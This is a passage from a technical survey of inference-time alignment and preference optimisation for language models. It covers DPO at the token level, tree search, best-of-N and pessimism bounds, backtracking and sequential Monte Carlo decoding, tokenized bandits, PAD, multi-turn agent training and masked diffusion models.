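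The derivation by Chen and colleagues is sound only if $Q$ means the soft Q-function, but they write $Q^{\pi_\theta}$, the usual symbol for the expected return if $\pi_\theta$ generates the remaining tokens. Their proof splits $Q^{\pi_\theta}$ into a reward and the value of the current prefix, and this value cancels when one compares two tokens. The usual definition instead has the value of the next prefix, which depends on the token. The difference doesn't matter for soft values, which are all zero here, but it changes the result for ordinary values. In the two-token example, the soft Q-values of B and A differ by 0.29, while their ordinary Q-values under $\pi_\theta$ differ by 0.60, because $\pi_\theta$ receives further implicit reward after B.

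On this reading, it is unclear why the token version needs a second model. After DPO training, everything in the formula for $\bar\pi$ except $\alpha$ is known, and finding $\alpha$ for one prefix is quick. Writing a 200-token response involves only 200 prefixes, though Chen and colleagues reject this calculation because text has exponentially many. The exact search policy would then be a sharpened version of the preference model and would look no further ahead than that model does. The experiments do not compare this exact policy with the trained search model. Learning the search policy has a clearer purpose in the sentence version, where finding $\alpha$ would require listing all possible sentences, which is impossible.

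The asymptotic equivalence in the paper links $\bar\pi$ to the visit counts of a search with many simulations. IT-PO runs no simulations, so a small simulation budget does not distort its target, which is an advantage over copying visit counts. However, the equivalence doesn't mean that IT-PO plays as well as AlphaZero would with the same budget. It applies to a search with the same Q-values and $\lambda$, but deeper search helps mainly by improving the Q-values.

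In practice, IT-PO also sets $\lambda$ differently, as 8 divided by the number of tokens in the response. At the first token of the two-token example, the search policy would choose B 72% of the time with the $\lambda$ for a 20-token response and 95% of the time with the $\lambda$ for a 200-token response. The theorem allows only one value of $\lambda$ per prefix, but the preferred and rejected responses in a pair, which start from the same prompt, get different values if their lengths differ. Dividing by length keeps long responses from dominating the loss, but it has no basis in the search that IT-PO is meant to approximate.

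The experiments also don't show whether token-level or sentence-level steps work better. Chen and colleagues tested the token version only on dialogue and the sentence version only on reasoning and chess. Feng and colleagues likewise used one kind of step per task. A direct test would run both versions on the same task with the same model and amount of computation.

### Tree search as a source of preference pairs

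Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, combine search and preferences the other way round. They run an explicit tree search during training and use it to label individual reasoning steps. Each round works as follows:

1. The current model proposes reasoning steps, and the search explores them with AlphaZero's selection rule.
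2. A finished solution earns 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The model's own confidence that the reasoning so far is correct is added to this at every step.
3. At each depth of the tree, the step with the highest Q-value becomes the preferred response and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. Both continue the same prefix.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the next round searches with the new model.

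The token-level derivation of DPO requires complete responses, because the soft values of unfinished responses do not cancel. Pairs of steps avoid this problem if their labels reflect Q-values, which already account for possible continuations. The search provides such labels, although its Q-value estimates leave out the KL penalty.

The visit counts set the confidence in each label. If the search visited the preferred step 30 times and the rejected one 10 times, the loss gives the label a 75% probability of being right. The loss is lowest when the implicit reward of the preferred step exceeds that of the rejected one by $\log(30/10) \approx 1.10$. Training therefore fits the model to the ratio of visit counts, much as AlphaZero trains its network to imitate the search.

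Xie and colleagues' method raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by 5.9 points to 81.8% on GSM8K, by 5.8 points to 34.7% on MATH, and by 15.8 points to 76.4% on ARC-C, a set of science questions. These figures are not comparable with IT-PO's because the base models and training data differ. The method needs known answers and many simulations per step. For tasks where the initial model did poorly, such as MATH, Xie and colleagues added the correct reasoning steps to the training data.

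Xie and colleagues use two theorems to argue for running new searches in every round. If the pairs always come from a fixed policy that rarely produces some bad response, training may never correct a model that favours that response. If the pairs come from the latest model, training reaches the optimal response after more than $n+1$ rounds, where $n$ is the number of suboptimal responses. For text, $n is enormous, and the second theorem also assumes a loss of exactly zero in every round, which the DPO loss can approach but never reach. The theorems are therefore a reason to use fresh pairs, but not a way to estimate how many rounds a real model needs. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) also draws new step-level pairs from the current model in each round, and keeps only those whose estimated difference in quality exceeds a threshold.

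Trees can also supply data for reinforcement learning. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) samples several continuations from shared prefixes while training agents that call tools. On questions that require combining several facts, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 31.8% after training on separate attempts and 36.8% after training on branching ones with the same small budget. With a budget eight times as large, the scores were 33.9% and 36.1%. Branching seems to help most when there are few samples, since the attempts share a beginning that is generated only once.

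Searching over steps at test time may help less with models that already reason at length. *HyPER* (2026) reports a test on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to reason before answering. A majority vote over sampled complete solutions solved 83.3% of the problems. A step-level tree search solved 80.0% with eight branches, which is one problem fewer, and 83.3% with 16. These results give no reason to prefer the tree search, but the test is too small to rule out a benefit.

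## What can be proved about search

The earlier bounds for Transfer Q* and for tree-search visit counts assume exact or fixed values. A real search uses an imperfect reward model or learned values, and it can draw only a limited number of samples. The unit of action then affects the guarantee because it determines how rare a good action can be and where scoring errors enter.

### Best-of-N and coverage

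Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse searches that treat the whole response as one action. (Three of them also developed χPO.) The search samples responses from the reference policy and scores them with a reward model $\hat r$, which only approximates the true reward $r^*$. For a given prompt, they measure the reward model's error on the reference policy's own responses:

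$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big]$$

They measure coverage with the coefficient $C$ from the analysis of χPO. If a good policy $\pi^*$ always writes one response, and the reference policy writes it with probability $p$, then $C = 1/p$. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the expected reward of $\pi^*$ by at most

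$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term shrinks as the search finds better responses, and keeping it small requires $N$ to grow in proportion to $C$. A response with probability 1/1,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples.

The second term accounts for errors in the reward model. Best-of-N returns any given response with at most $N$ times its reference probability, so the squared error on the returned response averages at most $N\varepsilon^2$. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score of 1, and the reward model correctly scores all others below 1. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Best-of-100 returns a worthless response 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time.

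With $C = 64$ and $\varepsilon = 0.008$, the best number of samples is about 400, where both terms equal 0.16. Huang and colleagues prove that no search of this kind can guarantee a loss below the order of $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, or 0.064 here. They also prove that best-of-N cannot always reach this limit, whatever $N$ is.

Search can nearly reach the limit if no response has a ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ far above the average. This holds for problems with checkable answers when $\pi^*$ is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, because every correct answer then has the same ratio.

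### Pessimism about high scores

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, inference-time pessimism, penalises the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The ideal solution multiplies each response's reference probability by

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the two-token example with $\beta = 1$, this policy writes BA 47% of the time, AA and AB 26% each, and never BB. The method samples $N$ responses to estimate $\lambda$, then goes through sampled responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier.

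As with χPO, the penalty keeps this multiplier below roughly $1/\beta$. With $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, the loss is of order $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, which matches the limit. In the numerical example, this takes about 1,000 samples. More samples cannot push the loss above the bound, because $\beta$ now limits the departure from the reference policy. But developers rarely know $C$ or $\varepsilon$, so $\beta$ still needs tuning.

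Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with pessimism on GSM8K, using up to 8,192 samples per problem and Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy. With a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to ordinary sampling, and pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism raised it by 12.4%. The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers picked its best $\beta$ but did not tune $N$ for best-of-N.

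Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to the measure of success because human comparisons do not give rewards a fixed scale. Doubling every score changes $\varepsilon$ but not which response best-of-N picks. They measure how often the reward model misranks two reference responses, and judge the search by its win rate against the reference policy. Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse. Too large an $N$ still does harm, and they use a different penalty to prevent it.

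Win rate is closer to what preference labels record, but it doesn't measure how bad the losing answers are. The earlier analysis is more relevant to applications where a rare terrible answer matters.

Response length affects coverage, although it does not appear in either analysis. An earlier section showed that $C$ can exceed a billion for a policy that always writes one particular 200-token response.

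### How small errors multiply

Choosing one token at a time can take far fewer attempts than sampling complete responses. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest ratio of optimal to reference probability for a complete response with the largest ratio for a single next token. Suppose the optimal policy doubles the probability of every token in a 200-token response. Rejection sampling of complete responses may then take about $2^{200}$, or $10^{60}$, attempts, while sampling each token separately takes about 400.

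The saving requires good values. Ideal guided decoding weights each candidate token by $W(s) = e^{V^*(s)/\beta}$, the exponential of the soft value of the new prefix $s$. If an estimate $\hat W$ is always within a factor of $1+\eta$ of the truth, each next-token probability can be off by a factor of $(1+\eta)^2$. Over a response, the errors can multiply to

$$(1+\eta)^{2H}$$

With 200 tokens, this is 54 for $\eta = 0.01$ and about $4 \times 10^{16}$ for $\eta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an $\eta$ of 0.1 corresponds to an error of only about 0.01 in the soft value.

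Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the reference policy picks a, b or c with equal probability, and a response is acceptable if it contains no c. The estimate is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%. The search then picks a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. Over 200 tokens, responses contain 105 a's on average instead of 100, which is hard to notice because the standard deviation is about 7. But the response consisting only of a's is 11,000 times as likely as it should be. Over 10,000 tokens, the average is 5,238 instead of 5,000 and the standard deviation is only 50, so almost every response shows the bias.

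In another example, the value estimate lags one token behind. It gives every candidate for the next token the same score, so the search follows the reference policy. One token later, the estimate reflects whether the previous choice was good, but a search that only moves forward can't change that choice.

Errors do not multiply if the estimates are consistent, meaning that $\hat W(s)$ equals the reference policy's average of $\hat W$ after one more token. The intermediate values then cancel, so the probability of a response is off by a factor of at most $(1+\eta)^2$, however long the response is. The implicit values of a DPO model are consistent because its next-token probabilities sum to one, but the estimates of a separately trained value network are not guaranteed to be.

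Search can also fail when its values are exact. Suppose responses have 20 tokens, each 0 or 1, and the reference policy is uniform. A response starting with 1 always earns 0.002. A response starting with 0 earns 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward under the reference policy is therefore 0.002 if the first token is 1 and about 0.001 if it is 0. Beam search that ranks partial responses by expected reward drops every response starting with 0 unless it keeps more than 1,024 partial responses. Sampling responses in proportion to their reference probability times their reward would earn about 1/3 on average.

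### A random walk that deletes tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore allow the search to go back. Their algorithm, VGB, walks at random on the tree of prefixes. At each step it stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it makes one of these moves from the current prefix $s$:

- It deletes the last token, with weight $\hat W(s)$.
- It adds token $a$, with weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ times the $\hat W$ of the new prefix.

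In the two-token example with $\beta = 1$, the prefix B has $W = 4$. Adding A has weight 3.5 and adding B has weight 0.5, so the walk deletes B in half of its moves from there. If the estimate for B were 8 instead of 4, ordinary token sampling would start with B 73% of the time instead of 57% and write BA 64% of the time instead of 50%. VGB would also enter B too often, but it would delete B in two thirds of its moves from that prefix.

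In the long run, the two effects cancel exactly. If each move's weight is multiplied by the reference probability of the prefix it starts from, a move from $s$ to a longer prefix has the same weight as the move back. In a walk with this symmetry, the time spent at a prefix is proportional to the total weight of its connections. A complete response has only one connection, with weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so complete responses appear in the optimal proportions even when the values of unfinished ones are wrong.

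Errors in the value estimates still affect the running time. The main theorem assumes that the final reward is exact and that every other estimate is within a factor of $1+\eta$ of the true value. After about $H^2(1+\eta)^4$ steps, the walk is at a complete response with probability at least $1/(8(1+\eta)H)$, and the distribution of these responses is almost exactly that of the optimal policy. Restarting until the walk ends at a complete response brings the total to about $H^3$ steps. Changing the walk so that it stays longer at complete responses reduces the total to about $H^2$. For a response of $H = 200$ tokens, this is 40,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with 200 for generating from left to right.

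Learned values are rarely accurate at every prefix. A second theorem requires them to be accurate only on average over the optimal policy's text, and it doesn't need the exact final reward. Its guarantee is much weaker, and the number of steps grows as $H^5$. For 200 tokens and nearly exact values, 90% of the responses the optimal policy would write are at least 1/96,000 as likely under VGB as under the optimal policy. Best-of-N can then pick good responses from VGB's outputs, but this bound would require a great many outputs.

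Value functions usually train on the reference policy's text, but low average error on that text is not enough for token-level guidance. Guidance can lead the search to prefixes so rare under the reference policy that large errors on them barely affect the average. Best-of-N needs only a small mean squared error on reference responses. Token-level search therefore needs less coverage than response-level search, but more accurate scores.

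Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on tasks where a response is either acceptable or not:

- **Brackets.** A small model had to complete 32-token strings of matching brackets. Block versions of best-of-N and rejection sampling, with many settings, did not beat VGB on accuracy and diversity at once.
- **Python tests.** Qwen2.5 0.5B wrote test cases for a function. VGB matched the ideal distribution of lengths better than token sampling, with an error of 70 against 92. It did about equally well on the types of object and the number of distinct tests.
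- **Avoiding the letter e.** The same model wrote 32-token sentences without the letter. GPT-4o mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from the standard method, which blocks forbidden tokens as they come up.

VGB usually needed more computation. The experiments stopped the walk at the first complete response. The theorems don't cover this stopping rule, and it can bias the result. None of the tests used a reward model trained on human preferences, so they don't show how much backtracking would improve ordinary chat responses.

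### Keeping many partial responses

Sequential Monte Carlo works in parallel, whereas VGB makes its moves one after another. It keeps $N$ partial responses, extends each by a token or a block, and weights each by its new estimated value divided by its old one. It then draws $N$ partial responses in proportion to these weights, so those with high weights tend to be copied and those with low weights tend to be dropped.

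Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the total variation distance from the target distribution, the largest difference in the probability of any event:

$$H\sqrt{\frac{K(D+1)}{N}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $K$ is the largest ratio of optimal to reference probability for a single action, and $D$ measures the average error of the values. With exact values and $K = 2$, the bound for reaching a distance of 0.1 is 8 million partial responses with 200 single-token steps and 20,000 with ten 20-token blocks. But if the optimal policy can double the probability of every token, $K$ rises to about a million for a 20-token block, and the bound rises to 10 billion. Blocks have the better guarantee only if the optimal policy differs from the reference policy at just a few tokens.

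A small $\beta$ also raises $K$. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that this makes rejection sampling at each step infeasible under strong alignment.

Some dependence on length is unavoidable. If the values are only accurate to within a constant factor, any method of this kind that doesn't look ahead needs at least about $\log H/\log\log H$ partial responses. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that the computation needed can grow exponentially with length if there is no guidance for unfinished responses, or if the guidance values are too inconsistent from one step to the next.

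These bounds only partly explain practical results. On Math500, a set of competition problems, sequential Monte Carlo with 32 partial responses beat best-of-32 on most problems, although the bound guarantees nothing at that size. More accurate values did not go with more correct answers, and often went with fewer. Golowich and colleagues suggest that closeness to a target distribution may be the wrong way to explain success on such problems.

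### The tokenized bandit

All these methods start with a reward model or value estimates. Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, ask whether a system could learn what users want while it serves them. In each of $T$ rounds, a user sends a prompt, the system picks up to $H$ tokens without revising earlier ones, and the user returns a noisy score for the whole response. Regret here compares the system with one that always gives the best response.

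Without further assumptions, efficient learning is impossible. Even if every user sends the same prompt, each of the $n^H$ possible responses of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $n$ could have an unrelated score. Regret can then be of order $\min(\sqrt{n^H T},\, T)$ after $T$ rounds. With 100,000 tokens and responses of only two tokens, there may be no useful learning in the first 10 billion rounds in the worst case. Assuming that scores are linear in known features of the text doesn't solve the problem, because the features of a short prefix may carry no information about the scores of the responses that begin with it.

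Shin and colleagues therefore assume "diminishing distance with more commons" (DDMC). For any prefixes $y$ and $z$ of equal length and any token $v$, the utility $u$ must satisfy

$$|u(y,v) - u(z,v)| \le |u(y) - u(z)|$$

Because adding the same token to two prefixes never widens the gap between them, the system can choose greedily. If it has already departed from the best response, copying that response's next token would not widen the gap, and the greedy choice is at least as good as copying.

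With linear scores, one algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights for the features and picks, at each position, the token with the highest score under any of those weights. Its regret over $T$ rounds is of the order of $cH\sqrt{dT\log T}$, where $H$ is the maximum response length, $d$ is the number of features and $c$ limits how far the features of prefixes can differ from those of complete responses. Without linear scores, and with a single repeated prompt, a simpler algorithm tries each of the $n$ candidate tokens at each position and keeps the best, with regret of the order of $nHT^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$. Even with $n=15$ and $H=30$, this bound becomes informative only after roughly 2 billion rounds.

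The linear result also assumes that the first token to depart from the best response changes the utility by at most some $\delta$ of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. Together with DDMC, this means that each token of a response as long as the best one can widen the gap by at most $\delta$, so the whole response is at most $H\delta$ worse. A system that learned nothing and wrote arbitrary responses of the right length would therefore have regret of order $H\sqrt{T}$, no worse than the theorem's rate.

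DDMC is also implausible for language. "You should always" and "You should never" are about equally useful as fragments, but adding "leave hot oil unattended" makes the first dangerous advice and the second good advice. The two-token example also violates the assumption, since the expected rewards after A and B differ by 0.13 but the rewards for AA and BA differ by 0.85.

Shin and colleagues tested the assumption on two question-and-answer datasets. The distance between Llama 3 8B's internal representations of two texts tended to fall as the texts shared more final tokens. This held only on average, while the theorem requires it for every pair, and the distances did not measure user preferences. A weaker version of DDMC requires only that the gap be no wider after $k$ shared tokens, but the search must then compare all $n^k$ continuations. The weaker version would not help with "always" and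 "never", where the gap persists after the shared words.

### The guarantees compared

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Unit of action | Required knowledge | Dependence on length | Failure case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N (Huang and colleagues) | response | rewards accurate on average over reference responses; a well-chosen $N$ | through coverage, which can worsen exponentially | a large $N$ finds rare responses with inflated scores |
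| Inference-time pessimism (Huang and colleagues) | response | the same accuracy; a well-chosen $\beta$ | through coverage | can do badly on win rate |
| Token sampling (Rohatgi and colleagues) | token or block | exact soft values | cost grows as $H$ | small errors multiply |
| VGB, main theorem (Rohatgi and colleagues) | token or block | exact final reward; values within a constant factor at every prefix | $H^3$ steps, or $H^2$ with a modified walk | values are badly wrong at prefixes that are rare in training |
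| Sequential Monte Carlo (Golowich and colleagues) | token or block | values accurate on average over the optimal policy's prefixes; no very large probability ratios | $H^2$ partial responses, extended in parallel | long blocks that the reference policy rarely writes |
| Tokenized bandit, linear scores (Shin and colleagues) | token | known features; DDMC; tiny effect of the first departure | regret grows as $H$ | shared words widen the gap between two prefixes |

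## Which tasks and models each formulation suits

The guarantees in the previous section assume that a search can obtain the samples, probabilities and scores it needs, but a commercial model may return only finished text. The token-level formulation also assumes that the model writes the whole response itself, from left to right, which is not true of every task or model.

### What each method needs

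| Method | From the model that writes | From the scorer | Same vocabulary needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | complete responses | a score for each complete response | no |
| Block search | continuations of a given prefix | a score for unfinished text | no |
| Token guidance with a reward model | next-token probabilities | a score for each candidate prefix | no, if the scorer reads ordinary text |
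| Token guidance with log ratios | next-token probabilities | token probabilities from two more models | yes |
| Training | the parameters | a reward model or preference pairs | only for token rewards from another model |

Best-of-N has the fewest requirements, and inference-time pessimism adds none. Block search needs an interface that can continue a given text, which weak-to-strong search used to guide GPT-3.5. Token guidance also needs next-token probabilities and a way for the user to choose the next token.

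A log ratio for a token exists only if the scoring models have that token in their vocabularies. If one model has "unhappy" as a single token and another splits it into "un" and "happy", the second model has no single next-token probability for the whole word.

### PAD: one reward model for many preferences

Some users want expert answers and others want humour, and training a separate language model for each preference is expensive. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, instead train one reward model that covers many preferences. It gives each token a weighted sum of features:

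$$R(p, s_t, y_t) = w_p^\top \phi(s_t, y_t)$$

The features $\phi$ describe the token in its context, and the weights $w_p$ express how much preference $p$ values each feature. Training uses a DPO-style loss in two stages. The first learns the features with fixed weights, and the second freezes the features and learns the weights for different preferences. During generation, PAD takes the ten most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

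$$\log \pi_{\text{LM}}(v \mid s_t) + \beta\, w_p^\top \log \frac{\hat\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{LM}}$ is the unchanged language model, the features are the log ratios from the reward model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance.

The theory behind PAD is that a new preference needs only new weights. This holds exactly for the expected reward of a fixed policy, but the optimal policy changes with the preference. In the two-token example, suppose a user cares twice as much about the reward. Doubling the implicit rewards makes the model start with B 64% of the time, while the optimal policy for the doubled reward starts with B 74% of the time.

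Chen and colleagues also bound the loss on a new preference by the product of the response length, the largest feature size and the distance to the nearest known preference. For 200 tokens, a feature size of 1 and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 2. The bound applies to a policy that picks the best action under any of the known preferences, which is not quite what PAD does.

The PAD experiments used Llama 3 8B and covered helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table gives average win rates against the unguided model, with GPT-4 as the judge. MetaAligner is a separate model that rewrites answers.

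| Method | P-Soups, one quality at a time | P-Soups, all three | HelpSteer2, one quality at a time | HelpSteer2, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference stated in the prompt | 78% | 76% | 75% | 60% |
| MetaAligner | 77% | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| PAD | 84% | 78% | 80% | 69% |

Stating the preference in the prompt is much simpler and achieves most of the gain in three of the four columns. PAD did better than both alternatives on eight combinations of preferences that were absent from its training, such as expert, informative and creative answers.

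The same reward model also guided four other language models, with win rates of 75% to 85%. The four included Gemma and Mistral models, whose vocabularies differ from Llama 3's, so the formula needs an extra step to match their tokens. PAD took two to three times as long as ordinary greedy decoding and used 17 GB more memory.

A developer without access to token probabilities can still use the reward model to choose among complete responses. When Chen and colleagues tested this with ten responses, choosing among them beat token guidance on some qualities, but the results varied more between runs.

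### Qualities of the whole text

Every prefix has a soft value, whatever the reward measures, so the token-level formulation can represent a reward for consistency or a good ending. However, it is hard to estimate that value early enough to use it.

Suppose a story calls its hero an only child in the first paragraph and mentions the hero's sister in the last. An accurate value function does not drop at the first sentence, because the story can still be consistent, but it drops at the word "sister". Token guidance can therefore prevent the contradiction if its scorer takes the whole prefix as input. A method that scores segments separately would miss it, because neither sentence is wrong by itself.

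A joke is harder because the set-up has little value apart from the ending it makes possible. Suppose one set-up in 30 allows a good ending, and the model finds that ending once in 30 attempts. Best-of-N needs 900 complete jokes on average to find a good one. A search that could identify the right set-up would need about 30 set-ups and 30 endings, but its scorer would have to predict from the set-up alone whether a good ending was possible. The reward model in the TreeBoN experiment could not make similar predictions, since its score for the first third of a response barely predicted the final score.

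PAD's results for humour are compatible with this, because a humorous tone can appear in every sentence, giving token guidance something to reward from the start. On P-Soups, PAD raised the average humour score from −0.93 to 1.50, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the unguided ones 88% of the time. The experiment did not test whether jokes had good endings.

Choosing among complete responses is the safer method for qualities that appear only at the end, provided good responses are not too rare. Training with a reward at the end is also possible, since the policy gradient doesn't need scores for prefixes.

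### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, or when an agent uses tools, the model writes only part of the text. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes such an episode as a series of turns, each made of tokens, with one reward on the model's final token. Write $h_k$ for everything before the model's turn $k$, $a_k$ for that turn, and $o_{k+1}$ for the reply from the user or tool. An episode has probability

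$$\prod_k \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\, P(o_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k)$$

#### What survives random replies

Training cannot change $P$, so the REINFORCE gradient has terms only for the model's own tokens. The token-level and turn-level versions therefore still agree for fresh samples. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) prove that the KL penalty also splits into a sum over the model's decisions, because $P$ is the same under both policies and the reply probabilities cancel.

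The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective no longer works for whole episodes. It would make episodes with helpful users more common, which no policy can do. Suppose the user's reply leads to a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the model writes. With $\beta = 1$, the earlier formula for soft values gives 1.43, but the best achievable value is 1. The Bellman equations remain correct if the Q-function averages over the possible replies:

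$$Q^*(h_k, a_k) = r(h_k, a_k) + \mathbb{E}_{o_{k+1}}\big[V^*(h_{k+1})\big]$$

The cancellation that DPO depends on no longer occurs, because for each reply the sum now contains the difference between the value after that reply and the expected value. In this example, that difference is +1 or −1. It is due to chance, but ordinary DPO treats it as a result of the model's choices. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes multi-turn versions of DPO, including DMPO and M-DPO.

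Search is also harder to use when actions can't be undone. Best-of-N has to run the whole task $N$ times, which works in a simulator but not when each run makes a real purchase, such as a ticket. A search that backtracks can delete the model's own tokens but can't take back a message that a user has already read.

#### The turn as an action

Nothing outside the model changes while it writes a turn. Because most tokens have no external effect, *Let It Flow* (2025) argues for treating each span of tokens that ends with a tool call as one action. Other work treats each token as an action. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts each turn's reward on its last token, and *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) separates reasoning tokens from those that reach the environment and weights each token individually.

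Judging each turn separately can be misleading. Shani and colleagues point out that a chatbot that asks a clarifying question may look less helpful than one that answers at once, until one sees the user's reply. They therefore train on comparisons of complete conversations. In their main experiment, a teacher model taught a topic to a simulated student, and Gemini Ultra judged the conversations.

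With a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, RLHF with conversation-level labels beat RLHF with turn-level labels in 82% of comparisons. With a 770-million-parameter model, it won only 55%. A variant of MTPO, the method proposed in the same study, beat conversation-level RLHF in 86% and 71% of comparisons. MTPO is designed to find a policy that no other policy beats in direct comparison, without assuming that a single score explains every preference. These are small, old models, and an AI judge supplied both the training labels and the final ratings, but the comparison of label types used the same models throughout.

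The convergence proof for MTPO applies whether each action is a token or a turn, for policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state. When the KL penalty dominates, the bound is proportional to $H^3 L^2$, where $L$ is the logarithm of one over the smallest reference probability of any action. Grouping $\ell$ tokens into one turn divides $H$ by $\ell$ and can multiply $L$ by $\ell$, in which case the bound shrinks by a factor of $\ell$. The bound is still far too large to predict how long real training takes.

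Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, compare the two units directly. They argue that token-level value functions are hard to learn here because some transitions add one token and others add a whole reply. Their version of PPO estimates one value per turn. The table gives average rewards on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes:

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO over tokens | PPO over turns |
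|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B with reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The turn-level version performed better in every comparison, though only slightly on WebShop. Some of the improvement may come from advantage estimation. With a decay factor of 0.95, a reward four turns away keeps 81% of its direct influence, while a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps almost none. Li and colleagues therefore had to leave the factor at 1 for tokens but could tune it for turns.

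GRPO also has a problem in later turns because it compares each result with the average for the original task. After a lucky tool result, almost any continuation gets a positive advantage. This does not bias REINFORCE without discounting, but GRPO uses clipping, which treats positive and negative advantages differently. *SeeUPO* shows that GRPO therefore lacks the guarantee of steady improvement that PPO has when its value function is perfect.

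*SeeUPO* treats each turn as the action of a separate agent and updates the last turn first, so each earlier turn adapts to later turns that have already improved. Under the paper's assumptions, this process converges to the best policy without a value network. On two tests of tool use, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 60.8%, a relative improvement of 43% to 55% over the other algorithms.

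The choice of unit also matters for tree search during training. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* normally branches after a complete step, which consists of a thought, a tool call and its result. In an additional experiment, the tree could branch at any token the model had written. On the multi-fact questions described earlier, token-level branching scored 22.2%, compared with 36.8% for step-level branching and 31.8% for training on separate attempts. The researchers suggest that branching in the middle of a step wastes samples and gives misleading credit. They had to build the token version themselves, so a better design might narrow the gap.

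### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with a response made entirely of masks. At each step it predicts a distribution over tokens for every masked position and fills in some of those positions, in any order. The state is a partly filled text instead of a prefix, and an action is a choice of both a position and a token.

The KL-regularised objective, its exact solution and the guarantees for best-of-N still apply, because they concern only complete responses. Soft values also carry over, with an average over the ways to fill the remaining masks. If the model fills the second position first in the two-token example, the soft value is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 with A there and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 with B. The optimal policy picks A with probability 5/7, then puts B in the first position with probability 7/10, which gives BA its usual probability of 1/2.

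The order therefore makes no difference when the values are exact, but it can when they are rough estimates, because the two options differ by 0.92 at the second position and by only 0.29 at the first. A diffusion model could in principle write a joke's ending before its set-up.

The left-to-right chain rule no longer describes how the model generates text. The model can produce the same response in many orders, and training uses a bound on the response's probability rather than its exact value. Methods that add up token log ratios, such as DPO and GSPO, therefore need approximations. Filling several positions at once causes another error, because the model chooses each token without conditioning on the others. If it filled both positions of the example independently, with the correct probabilities for each, it would write BB 16% of the time instead of 7%.

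#### TReASURe: search with a reward

*Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that keeps several partly filled texts. For each one, it picks a masked position at random and tries its most probable tokens. To score a candidate, it fills every remaining mask with the most probable token and applies the reward function to the result.

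If changing one token changes the reward by at most $c$, this score differs from the average reward of independently filled texts by at most

$$c \sum_{\text{masked } i} (1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the highest token probability at position $i$. With 100 masks, $p_i = 0.9$ and $c = 0.01$, the error is at most 0.1. But a single "not" can make a whole text inconsistent. With rewards between 0 and 1, $c$ is then 1 and the bound is 10, which is useless. The bound also concerns the average reward, not the soft value.

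Yu and colleagues state a theorem that keeping more partial texts never lowers the final reward. This is not true of such searches in general. A wider search can fill its places with texts that look better at an intermediate step and drop the one that would have finished best. In their experiments, however, wider searches did score higher. The table gives classifier scores for 128-token texts, with toxicity included as a test of control:

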